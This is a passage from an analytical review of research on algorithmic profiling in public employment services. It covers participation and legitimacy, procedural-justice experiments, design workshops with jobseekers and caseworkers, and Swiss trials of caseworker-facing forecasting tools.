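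The caseworkers' contribution is less certain. Van den Berg and colleagues revised the paper in 2024, and the new abstract says that caseworkers' assessments add information only "to a lesser extent". Still, a model the researchers trained to imitate the caseworkers could not fully do so, which suggests that the caseworkers were using information that wasn't on file.

So jobseekers know something useful, but this supports only limited participation. The people in the German study supplied one number, and nobody asked them what the tool should predict or whether they wanted a tool at all. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, would class routine use of such answers as "participation as work", in which people improve a system by supplying it with data, often unpaid and without realising it. They argue that this work should at least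 require people's consent, let them opt out and give them some compensation.

It is also unclear whether the answers would stay informative once they affected jobseekers' profiles. The survey company promised confidentiality and told respondents that only academic researchers would use the data. Van den Berg and colleagues advise agencies not to let their own staff ask the question, since jobseekers may say what they think the agency wants to hear, or whatever gets them the treatment they prefer. An outside interviewer would help with the first problem but not the second, which also affects the question about confidence in Denmark's tool.

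Clients and staff may know more about other matters, such as which questions people misunderstand or which courses don't help people find work. The German study didn't test this. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that projects fail when they lack this kind of knowledge and rely on the views of experts and elites. They base this on the history of participation in development and public planning. Officials can't easily guess what clients know, because people who don't claim benefits tend to misjudge the views of those who do.

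### Who should decide which mistakes to tolerate

The German results also show that designing a tool involves more than technical choices, because the best predictor depends on which mistake is worse, and that can't be decided from the data. If an agency mainly wants to avoid paying for programmes that people don't need, it should rely on the jobseekers' own predictions, since about nine in ten of those who found work had expected to. If it wants to prepare everyone who will still be unemployed in six months, the caseworkers are the best guide, although they were the least accurate overall.

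Räz assigns this choice to policymakers, who set the prediction target and weigh the consequences of wrong predictions for jobseekers and for society. IZA World of Labor also stresses that building these tools requires normative decisions, and recommends continuous dialogue between data analysts, policymakers and caseworkers. Neither gives jobseekers a part in the decision, although they are the ones who get an unnecessary course or miss one they need when the prediction is wrong.

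Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy for public decisions, and a German survey study, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, applies them to algorithms. Output legitimacy comes from good results. Throughput legitimacy comes from an acceptable process, such as one people can inspect. Input legitimacy comes from basing the decision on what the affected people want and know.

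A profiling tool can have any of these without the others. A black box that shortened unemployment would have output legitimacy even if nobody understood it or had asked for it. An interpretable model contributes mainly to throughput legitimacy, because jobseekers can read the rule without having helped choose it. They may not learn why officials chose it either. The German study treats that justification as a separate requirement of accountability, along with the possibility of sanctions. *Participatory AI* (2025), a recent framework for participatory design, has a similar aim, to make AI "answerable to the communities it shapes".

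The case for input legitimacy is stronger for statistical profiling than for most software. Someone who dislikes a shopping site's recommendations can shop elsewhere, but a person who depends on unemployment benefits can't get them from another provider.

One objection is that jobseekers already have a say because they vote. Elected governments also have to consider taxpayers, employers and people who may lose their jobs next year, none of whom would be at a workshop for current jobseekers. Birhane and colleagues, who favour participation, accept much of this. They argue that participatory exercises can't replace democratic politics, particularly where the state uses coercion, as it does when it investigates claimants for fraud. They also point out that every invitation leaves some people out, typically the worst-off, those who read poorly and those with no time to attend. A tool could easily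 be treated as having a public mandate because a dozen articulate jobseekers approved it, though they have no authority to give one.

But a parliament that authorises profiling is unlikely to debate where the threshold should lie, or whether to equalise error rates between age groups. In practice, the agency or its contractor makes those choices. It would be reasonable for the legislature to decide whether an agency may profile people and for what purpose, and for those affected to have a share in the decisions that the law leaves open.

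Caseworkers can also get a say through their unions. Birhane and colleagues trace participatory design back to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers helped workers understand new technology so that their unions could bargain over it. The workers had leverage because the employer needed their labour. An agency doesn't need a jobseeker's cooperation in the same way, so jobseekers are more likely to need a formal right to a say.

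The argument that people are entitled to a say in how an agency sorts them doesn't depend on the effects of participation. It would apply even if their say made the predictions slightly worse, or if learning how the tool works made them angrier.

### Why being heard makes people accept a decision

The argument from acceptance does depend on effects, and it draws on a large body of psychological research. Until the 1970s, the leading account of fairness was equity theory, in which people compare what they get with what they put in. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker showed that this account was incomplete. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990), a thesis that reviews the early research, describes how their group ran mock legal disputes and varied the procedure separately from the result. Each side chose someone to present its case in the adversarial procedure, while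 the decision-maker investigated in the inquisitorial one. Participants rated the outcome as fairer after the adversarial procedure, whether they had won or lost.

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is power over the outcome, and process control is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. People were often willing to let a third party decide as long as they could put their own case. A later experiment found the same preference in several countries, regardless of the kind of court each used.

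Researchers came to call process control "voice", and its influence on how people judge outcomes the "fair process effect". *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, a review of who should have to live under flight paths, also describes this effect in decisions about how to divide benefits and burdens, which are closer to profiling than court cases are. In a 1988 review of the field, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler found that fair procedures also went with greater support for institutions and more compliance with their decisions. Tyler later applied this to the police and the courts, and argued that people will often accept an unwelcome decision from an authority that treats them fairly.

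Fair procedures seem to matter most when the outcome is bad, which would make them attractive to an employment agency that has to turn many people away. Brockner and Wiesenfeld documented this pattern in 45 samples in *An integrative framework* (1996). They also note that the fairness of a procedure mainly affects what people think of the institution, while their satisfaction with the result depends more on whether the result was fair. A jobseeker who was able to explain their situation may therefore think better of the agency and still resent not getting a training place.

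On Thibaut and Walker's account, people value voice because it helps them get a better outcome. If so, they should not value voice that can't change anything. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). The experimenter set each student a performance goal for a work task. One group could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal, a second only afterwards, when it was too late to have any influence, and a third not at all.

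The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who had no say did. The feeling of control explained only part of the effect of voice. People also seem to value being heard as a sign of respect.

The chance to give an opinion may make a procedure seem fairer even to people who don't take it. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to give an opinion predicted how fair they found the procedure, but actually giving one did not. An agency could therefore gain some goodwill from a comment form that hardly anyone fills in. Similarly, low use of an appeal procedure doesn't show that people don't value having it.

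A known exception comes from an experiment by Robert Folger (1977), in which children worked for pay that a supposed manager divided unfairly. Some could tell the manager what they thought would be fair, and others could not. When the division stayed unfair round after round, the children who had a say were more dissatisfied than those who did not. Menke cites a similar warning from Tyler and colleagues that giving people a say but no influence over the decision may increase feelings of injustice.

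Menke's own experiment supports the same conclusion. In a simulated performance appraisal, 104 students rated the procedure as fairer when comments could influence the result, and also when the person in charge treated the employee considerately. These effects were separate, so considerate treatment has some effect by itself but doesn't replace influence.

These results fit the 1990 experiment if people want a sign that someone has considered their view. People can feel heard without changing the decision, according to *Feeling heard*, a review of the concept. The students who spoke after the goal was set had one conversation, and nothing in it showed that the experimenter had dismissed them, whereas the children could see each round that the manager had not listened. Jobseekers are probably closer to the children's position, because they deal with the same agency for months. Someone who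 explains three times that they look after a sick parent, and gets the same score each time, has good evidence that nobody is listening.

Most of these experiments measured ratings of fairness, and a jobseeker can rate profiling as fair and still ignore the score or appeal against it. The participants also spoke about their own case, much as a jobseeker does when discussing a score with a caseworker, which is participation in use. In participation in design, 20 jobseekers might attend a workshop, while thousands of others learn only that somebody else was heard, if they learn of it at all. The classic experiments give little reason to expect that this will make those others more accepting.

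### When participation becomes persuasion

The 1990 experiment should worry anyone who supports participation as a way to lower resistance. It implies that an agency could make its decisions first, invite comments afterwards, and still get part of the reduction in resistance.

Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" and warn against it. They note that designers have used participatory methods where they expected the public to be sceptical of a product, and that development agencies saw local participation as a way to overcome resistance to their projects. In such cases the organisation has already settled on its plan and consults people to get them to agree to it.

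Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s worked through local chiefs. This made it look as though Africans were taking part in their own government while obliging them to obey colonial rules. Birhane and colleagues also quote Arnstein, who wrote that participation without a transfer of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". An agency could cite the minutes of a workshop to make the same claim when a claimant or a journalist objects to its tool.

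This criticism is right about motives, but consultation can improve a tool whatever the motive behind it. If a caseworker points out that jobseekers misread a question about their health, and the developers reword it, the data improve even if the manager called the meeting only to calm the staff. American companies that involved office workers in designing software in the 1970s and 1980s did so to save time and money, and some of the products improved. Sloane and colleagues don't reject consultation either, but they want organisations to design it for the particular setting, include the right people, and record what happened.

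However, the improvements tend to stay within the purpose the organisation has already chosen. Birhane and colleagues discuss workshop exercises for documenting datasets, in which participants have fixed roles and clearly defined tasks. These exercises can produce better data, but they leave little room to ask what the data are for. Better data could also make a harmful system more effective. A fraud model that targets the wrong group of claimants is still unacceptable, even if claimants helped to correct the addresses it uses.

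A practical way to tell the difference is to ask what the agency would have done if the answers had been unfavourable. If it had already signed the contract and announced the launch date, participants could only have influenced details. Participants with real influence can also refuse, and Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation. In their example, the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of its language in 2018, then declined to share the recordings with companies. It could refuse because it held the data. Jobseekers are in a weaker position because the agency already has their records and can usually build a model without asking them.

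### Acceptance and deserved acceptance

Suppose an agency consults jobseekers about its profiling tool, and complaints fall by half over the next year. The agency may have fixed the faults people were complaining about. Or people may feel better about a tool that hasn't changed, or have decided that complaining is pointless. Complaints fall by the same amount in all three cases, but only in the first do people have a better reason to accept the tool.

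A tool deserves acceptance if it could still be justified to the people affected once they understood what it does to them. That depends partly on its error rates, whether the people it selects for help do better as a result, and whether people can get mistakes corrected. None of these can be inferred from how little people resist the tool. Polish caseworkers, for example, went along with almost every score their tool produced, but that is poor evidence that the scores were right.

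Resistance can help an agency find faults in its profiling. If caseworkers keep overriding the score for clients who care for relatives, the model is probably missing a variable. If appeals come mostly from people just above an age limit, the agency should review the limit. Researchers could find some of these faults in the data, but not those that involve information nobody recorded. An agency that tries to reduce objections before reading them may miss these faults.

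Objections can also be mistaken. A jobseeker who wrongly believes that a high score will cut their benefits may refuse an early interview and miss help they would have wanted. A caseworker may dislike a model because it exposes a habit of favouring clients who are pleasant to deal with. In such cases, an agency can legitimately try to lower resistance, and explaining the tool or letting people question it is a respectful way to do so. But the agency needs reasons to think the tool is good other than its own success in persuading people.

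Agencies may judge participation by its effect on complaints because complaints are easy to count. Birhane and colleagues point out that many benefits of participation, such as new skills or a sense of power, are gradual and hard to measure. An agency that only counted complaints would have little reason to pay for a year of joint design work if a friendly meeting after the launch reduced complaints just as much.

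## What do jobseekers and caseworkers ask for when they help design such tools?

Agencies have rarely asked jobseekers to help design a profiling tool. Poland's did not, and its officials saw jobseekers' knowledge of how the tool worked as an obstacle. The evidence on what jobseekers and caseworkers would ask for therefore comes mostly from a handful of workshops and pilots that researchers have run with them. The participants said fairly little about models. They cared more about what the agency would do with the results, and some wanted the agency to work differently.

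### Orientation without pressure

Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, report on two workshops. The first is the expert workshop behind the paper that Räz cites. It was a five-hour Zoom meeting in May 2021 (2020 according to the earlier paper), with eight invited speakers and 29 other participants from universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry.

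Most participants were critical of profiling, but a more informative output made some difference. They generally preferred the Dutch Work Profiler, which gives counsellors a score for each risk factor to talk through with the client, to the Austrian tool, which gives a single score with little explanation. Some participants objected that both tools focused on individual causes of unemployment and neglected the economy and the local job market.

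An experienced job counsellor at the workshop had a more basic objection, which was that a counsellor's job is to find out what a client needs and make sure they get every service that suits them. The counsellor saw deciding who qualifies as a separate job, and the only one of the two that requires ranking clients. In the earlier paper, Delobelle and colleagues suggest a use of data that fits the counsellor's job better. A system could tell someone with an unusual career how many similar people the agency has seen, what they tried and how it turned out.

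The expert workshop lacked the perspective of jobseekers, so the researchers held a second one in Berlin in October 2021. The 13 participants were unemployed migrants aged 27 to 57, and most had refugee status. They discussed their experiences in three groups, drew the services they wanted onto posters of the agency's website, and reviewed a translated version of the Work Profiler.

Many of the jobseekers' requests were practical, including a chat with counsellors, a faster way to find current vacancies, a checklist for each stage of the job search, and a choice of languages. One participant thought the German in the profiling questionnaire was too difficult, although the researchers had invited only people with at least upper-intermediate German. Jobseekers who know less German would struggle with the questions and might never get a score to discuss.

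Participants disagreed about whether a person or a computer should assess them. Some found the online questions quick and easy. Others said a conversation better captures personal circumstances, such as childcare. Several wanted both. One participant said the way a counsellor talks to them matters more than whether the assessment is good or bad.

Participants also disagreed about how a low score would affect them. One expected to lose motivation and perhaps give up, while another expected to learn from it and improve. A third thought an assessment could help but warned that there was already "enough pressure", and that more would backfire. Most participants did not oppose profiling as long as the agency used it to guide them and not to deny them help.

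This is weaker support for statistical profiling than it sounds. Most participants assumed that the tool would resemble the psychological and skills assessments they had taken before, which tell people about their own abilities. Agencies mostly use profiling to ration help, so these participants had approved of a different kind of tool. All the participants were also on an 18-month training course that the employment service was paying for. Someone whom the service had refused a course might have been less open to its assessments.

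Scott and colleagues conclude that a tool based on these wishes would have jobseekers as its main audience. It would only provide information, without influencing who gets which services. They also want understandable outputs, full documentation and counsellors trained to explain a system's limits, all of which an interpretable model would make easier. Although they set out to study the design of algorithms, they came to think that no design could meet these needs within the present structure of employment services. In their view, agencies have to stop concentrating on administering scarce resources before they look for technical solutions.

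That goes well beyond what 13 people said in one day, and it doesn't settle how to choose when 300 people want 100 training places. Without a score, the agency could leave the choice to caseworkers, a queue or a lottery, but each of these would also disadvantage some people. One of the Berlin participants had obtained funding by convincing a counsellor in person, which favours people who are persuasive in German. An agency could offer a guidance tool to everyone and keep a separate rule for allocating places, but jobseekers would presumably want a say in that rule too.

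### What caseworkers want advice for

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop held with the Danish Association of Social Workers in October 2019. Of the 35 to 40 caseworkers who attended, nine or ten had worked in a job centre. The researchers explained different kinds of AI, then presented a fictional case of a 40-year-old with two children, an IT education, arthritis and early signs of depression. The group discussed four decisions in the case, and each caseworker voted on how far an algorithm should be involved.

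| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether an internship with a gentle start is right | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to switch to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

About three quarters of the votes were for advice. The caseworkers wanted it mainly to help them persuade managers and clients. Managers have to approve requests for medical records because the records cost money, and a caseworker could cite the algorithm's advice to justify the expense. To persuade a client, one caseworker imagined saying that an internship had benefited most people in the same situation.

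This second use may conflict with what the jobseekers in Berlin wanted. A client who is told that the data support an internship may be reassured, or may feel less able to refuse. Danish caseworkers can impose financial sanctions on clients who don't meet the requirements. An agency that consulted only its caseworkers could end up with a tool that strengthens their position against the people they assess, and still describe the process as participatory.

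Several caseworkers had doubts too. They questioned whether an algorithm could grasp complicated cases, and one compared relying on it to using satellite navigation, which leaves people lost when they don't have it. Another wanted a prompt that would point out, for instance, that a client had failed to complete any of nine internships, but insisted that it "should not be archived", because the caseworker still made the decision. Without a record, the client could not find out about the prompt or correct it.

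The researchers then interviewed four caseworkers and a manager, checked their findings with others by telephone, and observed six meetings with clients. The interviews cast doubt on some of the workshop votes. Nobody at the workshop had objected to involving an algorithm in requests for medical records, and many had seen the decision to request them as almost routine. In the interviews, caseworkers explained that a client may take such a request as a sign of distrust or a show of power, so the timing matters a lot. One had a client who was about to leave a psychiatric hospital and whose diagnosis was still unclear. Another had registered a woman as sick so that she could concentrate on treatment for cannabis use, although drug use alone didn't exempt her from the job-search rules.

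Flügge and colleagues therefore treat the votes with caution and conclude that caseworkers, too, oversimplify decisions when considering them in the abstract. This is a problem for agencies that plan to consult staff in a single afternoon. The workshop also didn't cover profiling in the usual sense, since none of the four decisions involved predicting long-term unemployment. Denmark's labour market agency already had a model for that, and the researchers noticed that caseworkers struggled to understand its prediction and didn't see what it was for.

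According to Scott and colleagues' summary, an earlier Danish study, *Shifting Concepts of Value* (Holten Møller, Shklovski and Hildebrandt, 2020), found that caseworkers placed little value on profiling tools. The caseworkers were more interested in whether algorithms could improve how the organisation worked, to the benefit of unemployed people.

In *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz and colleagues (2024) held a design workshop with employment consultants in Estonia who already use a profiling model. The consultants sketched their own interfaces for explaining the model's output, and wanted detailed feedback and suggestions that would help their clients succeed. Workers outside welfare have made similar requests. In *The AI-DEC* (2024), employees who designed explanations with a set of cards asked for advice on what to do to get a different outcome. One worker in management also wanted an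 explanation to appear when the system was uncertain, as a cue to step in.

A well-calibrated model can be used to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Advice on what to do would need separate evidence on what works, even if the model is easy to understand.

### A platform that shows jobseekers the market

The largest attempt to build a tool with both groups was HECAT, a project that ran from February 2020 to July 2023 with about €3.5 million in funding, according to the Employment Service of Slovenia's *HECAT project*. An Irish university led it, and the Slovenian service was a partner. Its researchers spent time in employment offices, and their motto was "working with, not on, the unemployed". The project produced a website, MyLabourMarket, with four tools.

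The first shows pay, employment and job stability by occupation. The second estimates how long the user is likely to stay unemployed. The third suggests other occupations that might suit the user's experience, and the fourth searches for jobs by qualities such as autonomy, flexible hours or meaningful work.

The second tool is a profiling model like those that agencies use, and one version has 12 variables. *Digital platform to connect the right jobs to the right people*, an EU summary of the project from CORDIS, points out that agencies have traditionally kept such predictions internal and used them to make decisions about people who had little idea how this worked. MyLabourMarket instead shows the prediction to the jobseeker, as a graph over time rather than a high or low rating, and the prediction isn't used to make decisions about them. In *Sustainable labour market integration*, Brébion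 and Leschke (2022), two of the project's researchers, wrote that the tool would not sort jobseekers into groups tied to particular services, because well-informed jobseekers would make the best choices for themselves.

The team tried the platform in employment offices in Ljubljana and Ptuj in September 2022 and March 2023. *Report on collected data during pilot including benchmarking* (Hansen, Pultz and Müller, 2023) evaluates both rounds. It gives a total of 45 participants, but its breakdown lists only 32 unemployed people and 11 counsellors. Most sat at a computer in the office, tried each tool and answered questions about it for an hour or more.

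Many participants liked the idea of the platform but had trouble using it. Both groups found the graphs hard to understand, even some that showed only how long people stay in a job. After an interviewer explained one, a jobseeker said that "a lot of information I'm not getting from here, but from you". The proposal to use interpretable models may run into the same problem, because the curves of an explainable boosting machine are no simpler than these graphs. A caseworker would have to do much of the explaining.

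Jobseekers also questioned whether the statistics were relevant. One said that what had happened between 2018 and 2021 didn't matter to someone looking for work now. Many expected real vacancies and were disappointed by a map that showed forecasts. The career tool suggested electrical engineering to someone who had entered web developer, writer and translator, and users wanted to know how much extra training such a change would take. Information about pay was more popular. HECAT's *Labour Market Visibility* (2023), a policy brief, notes that earnings are often the first thing active jobseekers look for. In slides published by NERI (2024), an Irish research institute, the team says its interviews showed how important income expectations are. One jobseeker thought the figures would help in negotiating a salary. Räz had imagined a caseworker using income data to advise people to expect less.

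People were divided over the estimate of how long a jobseeker would be unemployed. Counsellors mostly found it meaningful and close to what they already did, but several worried about showing it to clients. One said of a 290-day forecast, "Perhaps I won't show my clients this". About as many jobseekers found the estimate meaningful as found it irrelevant. One was glad to see a 90% chance of finding work within two months, but guessed that a longer forecast would discourage others. Many forecasts would probably be unwelcome, since the German study by van den Berg and colleagues showed that newly unemployed people tend to be too optimistic.

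The policy brief describes the same kind of estimate far more favourably. It says the team shared the estimate with over 40 people and that each of them found it insightful and encouraging. This is hard to reconcile with the evaluation, which quotes people who were confused or unimpressed. The evaluation is more credible, because it gives the participants' own words and the brief was written to promote the idea.

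In response to some of the feedback from the first round, the developers added a way to compare occupations, simplified the graph of the estimate and explained it in words, and redesigned the job-quality search around actual vacancies. The search still didn't produce proper results in the second round. Users also wanted to change one detail and see the effect. Hansen and colleagues recommend adding this to the estimate, so that people could see whether, for example, a training course would improve their prospects. This is reasonable, but it would need separate evidence on what courses achieve, as would the suggestions the Estonian consultants asked for.

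The platform wasn't ready during the pilots, so nobody used it in an actual job search and only a few caseworkers used it in counselling. Hansen and colleagues say they did not test its effects on job search, on meetings with caseworkers or on users' well-being. The pilots measured how people reacted to a prototype, with no comparison group, so they can't show whether it made anyone more willing to accept profiling.

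It is unclear how much the platform is used today. SETU, the university that led the project, reports in the undated *Embedding unemployment experiences in public employment services policy and practice* that good test results led to the platform's "sustained use" in the Slovenian service, but it has an interest in saying so and gives no user numbers. According to an undated summary by the Employment Service of Slovenia, case managers profile unemployed people within 15 days of registration and place them in one of three groups, from directly employable to needing in-depth consultation. If that is still the practice, jobseekers may have gained a source of information, but the agency sorts them as before.

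### People who expect harm from the agency

Where a tool can lead to an investigation, participants ask for more than better information. American child welfare agencies use predictive models to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes seven design workshops in the United States with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. The participants feared that these models would continue or worsen the system's existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, and also suggested alternatives with little or no technology.

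For these participants, the problem was largely the agency. An earlier American study of communities affected by child welfare algorithms found that general distrust of the existing system made people less comfortable with algorithmic decisions (Brown et al., 2019, cited in Kersing, *The Digital Welfare State*, 2026). With an interpretable model, such people could see exactly how the agency calculates a family's risk, but that wouldn't give them a reason to trust what the agency does next.

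Kersing's thesis describes similar distrust among people on benefits in the Netherlands, where municipalities pay social assistance and have used algorithms to look for fraud. Kersing studied existing practice rather than running a design workshop. The thesis draws on interviews with 17 unemployed benefit recipients and seven people who represent or help them, as well as letters from municipalities and a book by a recipient.

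The recipients felt their municipality treated them like thieves when it demanded information and like toddlers when they asked for some. One asked to see everything the municipality held about them, and an official told them to choose a department. The recipient couldn't choose sensibly because they didn't know what records existed. Some recipients knew the municipality sorted people into "personas", typical profiles that influenced how often they saw a work coach. One said their situation was too complicated to fit any persona.

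Kersing identifies four ways people dealt with these demands for data. Some tried to please the municipality, for instance by bringing a bag of medicines to a meeting to prove they couldn't work. Some fought, by questioning each request and insisting on written agreements. Some withdrew, and paid in cash so that officials who checked their bank statements would have less to comment on. Others asked a professional to call for them. A budget coach who had called the municipality both as a professional and as a mother found that it took her more seriously as a professional.

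Most of these tactics would not show up in a count of complaints, and some would distort the data that a profiling model uses. They could also distort participation, since someone who brings medicines to a meeting to satisfy an official may well tell a design workshop what they think the agency wants to hear. Many others won't come at all. Kersing had trouble recruiting benefit recipients because they feared an interview could damage their relationship with the municipality, particularly after a national scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. An agency that invites claimants to help design its fraud model would probably have even more trouble recruiting them, and those with the strongest objections could be the least likely to come.

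Kersing recommends giving people much more control over their data. They should be able to see it, decide how the municipality may use it and withdraw consent, with exceptions set out in advance. Officials should get regular time to question the tools they work with. A readable model would help, but people would also need the right to see their own file, and someone who must respond to their objections.

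### Who decides what participants can change

Participants changed a tool's features most clearly in Slovenia, where the developers were present and had planned a second version. They had less influence over its purpose. Several months before the first pilot, the researchers had announced that the platform would not sort people, based on their own fieldwork and their criticism of existing tools. People in Berlin and in the American workshops asked for a different purpose, but these were research exercises and no agency had promised to act on the results.

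None of the projects gave participants a veto. The closest thing to one was the "neither" column in the Danish vote, which received ten of the 86 votes, but those votes had no consequences. Some of the Dutch recipients refused individually, by disclosing as little as they could.

The organisers' questions also shaped the answers. The Danish caseworkers were asked how far an algorithm should be involved in four decisions, and they mostly found a role for an algorithm. The Americans were invited to imagine new uses of data, and some imagined doing without prediction. Either group might have answered differently if given the other's instructions. An agency that asks only which variables to include may hear no other objections and mistake that for consent.

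These studies were small, and their participants were mostly people willing to talk to researchers, so they are better evidence of what objections exist than of how common they are. None measured resistance before and after people took part, or compared participants with similar people who had no say, so they don't show whether taking part makes anyone more accepting. They do suggest that a readable model helps when jobseekers object that they can't understand the score or that it rests on a wrong entry. But it would not be enough to meet the Berlin participants' main condition, which was that the agency not use the assessment to pressure them or deny them help. An agency that refuses someone a training place because of their score breaks that condition even if it explains the score clearly.

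## How do caseworkers respond to profiling tools they can understand or overrule?

Caseworkers may behave quite differently at work than in a workshop, where they can think about a tool without a client waiting or a form to fill in. Two Swiss trials measured their behaviour at work directly. In both, caseworkers were free to disregard what the computer showed them.

### The Swiss tool whose advice caseworkers didn't follow

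Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report on a trial in 21 Swiss employment offices in the second half of 2005. They gave new software to 146 randomly chosen caseworkers, while 137 colleagues in the same offices worked without it. The software, which Räz calls a profiling tool, estimated for each type of programme how many months of stable work the client would have over the next year if they started that programme now. This went further than predicting long-term unemployment. In one example, the client could expect 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The software showed the best options in green and the worst in red.

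Caseworkers had a one-hour introduction to the software, and most then used it at least once, but they looked up the estimates for only 37% of their clients. Twenty-one caseworkers never looked at any, and almost nobody in Geneva did. In 12% of cases, the client got the top-ranked option in the following 90 days, the same share as in the control group, whose caseworkers couldn't see the ranking. The trial found no clear effect on employment, but this isn't evidence against the advice, because caseworkers didn't follow it.

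Failing to open the software is only part of the explanation, because even when caseworkers did look, the estimated effect on their choice of programme was about zero. Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to account for caseworkers choosing which clients to look up. Caseworkers had not already been choosing the recommended programmes, since the control group's choices were very different from the recommendations.

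Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were overconfident, or feared that the agency would later make the recommendations binding. Caseworkers may also have had goals for their clients other than employment. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Only 25% named a quick return to work, which the law emphasises. A caseworker who sends someone on a course to get them out of the house and talking to people again has little reason to reconsider because of a ranking by months of employment.

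Interest was probably even lower in reality, because the researchers excluded caseworkers who said in advance that they didn't want to take part. For future trials, Behncke and colleagues propose incentives such as bonuses for caseworkers who follow the recommendations. Such a trial would show whether the advice is any good, but the agency could no longer treat compliance as a sign of acceptance.

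### The forecast that caseworkers disliked but partly followed

In the second trial, caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg tested a "job chances barometer" in 2013 and 2014 (Arni and Schiprowski, *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, a 2015 report for the Swiss government). At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the client's motivation, health, wage expectations and job search, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. In a random half of cases, the next screen showed a statistical forecast in days beside the caseworker's own estimate, with a gauge running from low to high risk. In the other half, the caseworker filled in the same form but saw no forecast or gauge.

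The forecasts weren't very good, partly because 90% of the unemployment spells in the data were still going on when the researchers built the model. In 60% of cases, the forecast would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction, because it was longer when that estimate was too short or shorter when it was too long. Desiere and colleagues reported this figure as the share of correct predictions, which would be a stricter measure. Arni and Schiprowski themselves call the precision unsatisfactory.

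Of the 83 participating caseworkers, 74 answered a survey, and they judged the barometer negatively overall. They estimated that it added about eleven and a half minutes to a first meeting, and most considered this too much. One scoffed at a forecast of 141 days for an unskilled 56-year-old who spoke only French. Some saw the barometer as a competitor, and one wrote that nothing could replace human know-how. Others would have liked to be more involved in developing it.

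About 39% of the caseworkers agreed that a forecasting tool could be useful in general. The figure was 51% among those with less than ten years' service and 29% among those with more.

Some caseworkers complained because they didn't know what was in the model. When asked what else it should include, many listed facts, such as age, that it already took from the agency's records. They had apparently assumed that the forecast used only the answers on the form. An interpretable model would have cleared this up, and the caseworker who criticized the 141-day forecast could have seen how much the model added for being 56. That might have led to a better objection, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the caseworker more favorable to the tool.

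Caseworkers also judged the forecasts largely by how closely they matched their own estimates. They called a forecast realistic more than 90% of the time when it was within 15 days of their estimate, but only about half the time when it was four to six months away. This is a reasonable way to treat advice from an unreliable source, but it means that the forecasts they found most credible gave them the least new information.

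Caseworkers said the forecast hardly influenced their decisions, but it seems to have had some effect. About six weeks after the first meeting, they re-estimated how long the client would be unemployed. Among clients who registered from October 2013, a forecast of under 90 days made caseworkers about 15 percentage points less likely to raise their estimate, and a forecast of over 180 days made them about 16 points more likely to do so. Over the whole trial, these effects were smaller and mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

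### Did the Fribourg forecast help anyone find work?

Across all 5,806 jobseekers in the Fribourg trial, showing the forecast made no statistically significant difference to their return to work at any point in the first year. Räz writes that the trial found a faster return to work, but this is true only of part of the sample.

| Found a job within | Without regard to forecast | Effect of showing it, all clients | Effect, registered from October 2013 |
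|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.7% | +0.9 points | +1.9 points* |
| 6 months | 32.1% | +0.1 points | +2.2 points |
| 9 months | 43.8% | +0.9 points | +3.1 points* |
| 12 months | 50.1% | +1.1 points | +2.7 points |

(The second column is the average for all clients in the trial. An asterisk marks significance at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard.)

Arni and Schiprowski had a good reason to look at the later group separately, since caseworkers used the barometer much more as the trial went on. But they also looked at men and women, age groups, and short and long forecasts, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), an entry for the same trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials, lists 3,183 unemployment spells and a September 2013 start, which is close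 to the later group. But the entry dates from June 2026, twelve years after the trial ended, and a registration made after the results are known can't show that the researchers had always planned to focus on that group.

If the later result is real, it is an odd success for a profiling tool. The gain in the first three months came from clients with short forecasts. Caseworkers who saw a forecast of under 90 days brought the second meeting forward, shortening the wait by about an eighth. The forecast had no measurable effect on sanctions or on who was sent on programmes. Agencies introduce profiling to direct extra attention to the people who most need it, but these caseworkers may have given it to those likely to find work soon anyway, perhaps because quick successes look good on their record.

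The two Swiss trials show that a caseworker's opinion of a tool is a poor predictor of its influence. In Fribourg, caseworkers complained about the forecast but still adjusted their expectations to it, at least in the later months. Adjusting an estimate is also easier than changing which course a client takes. The 2005 software required caseworkers to change courses, and they could avoid doing so entirely by not logging in.

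### Why Polish caseworkers almost never overruled the computer

Poland used profiling nationwide from 2014 to 2019. A caseworker interviewed each jobseeker and entered the answers to 24 questions, which covered the person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter it. The computer turned the answers into points and put the person in one of three profiles. Each profile had its own list of permitted services, so the result could rule out a training course before anyone had discussed it.

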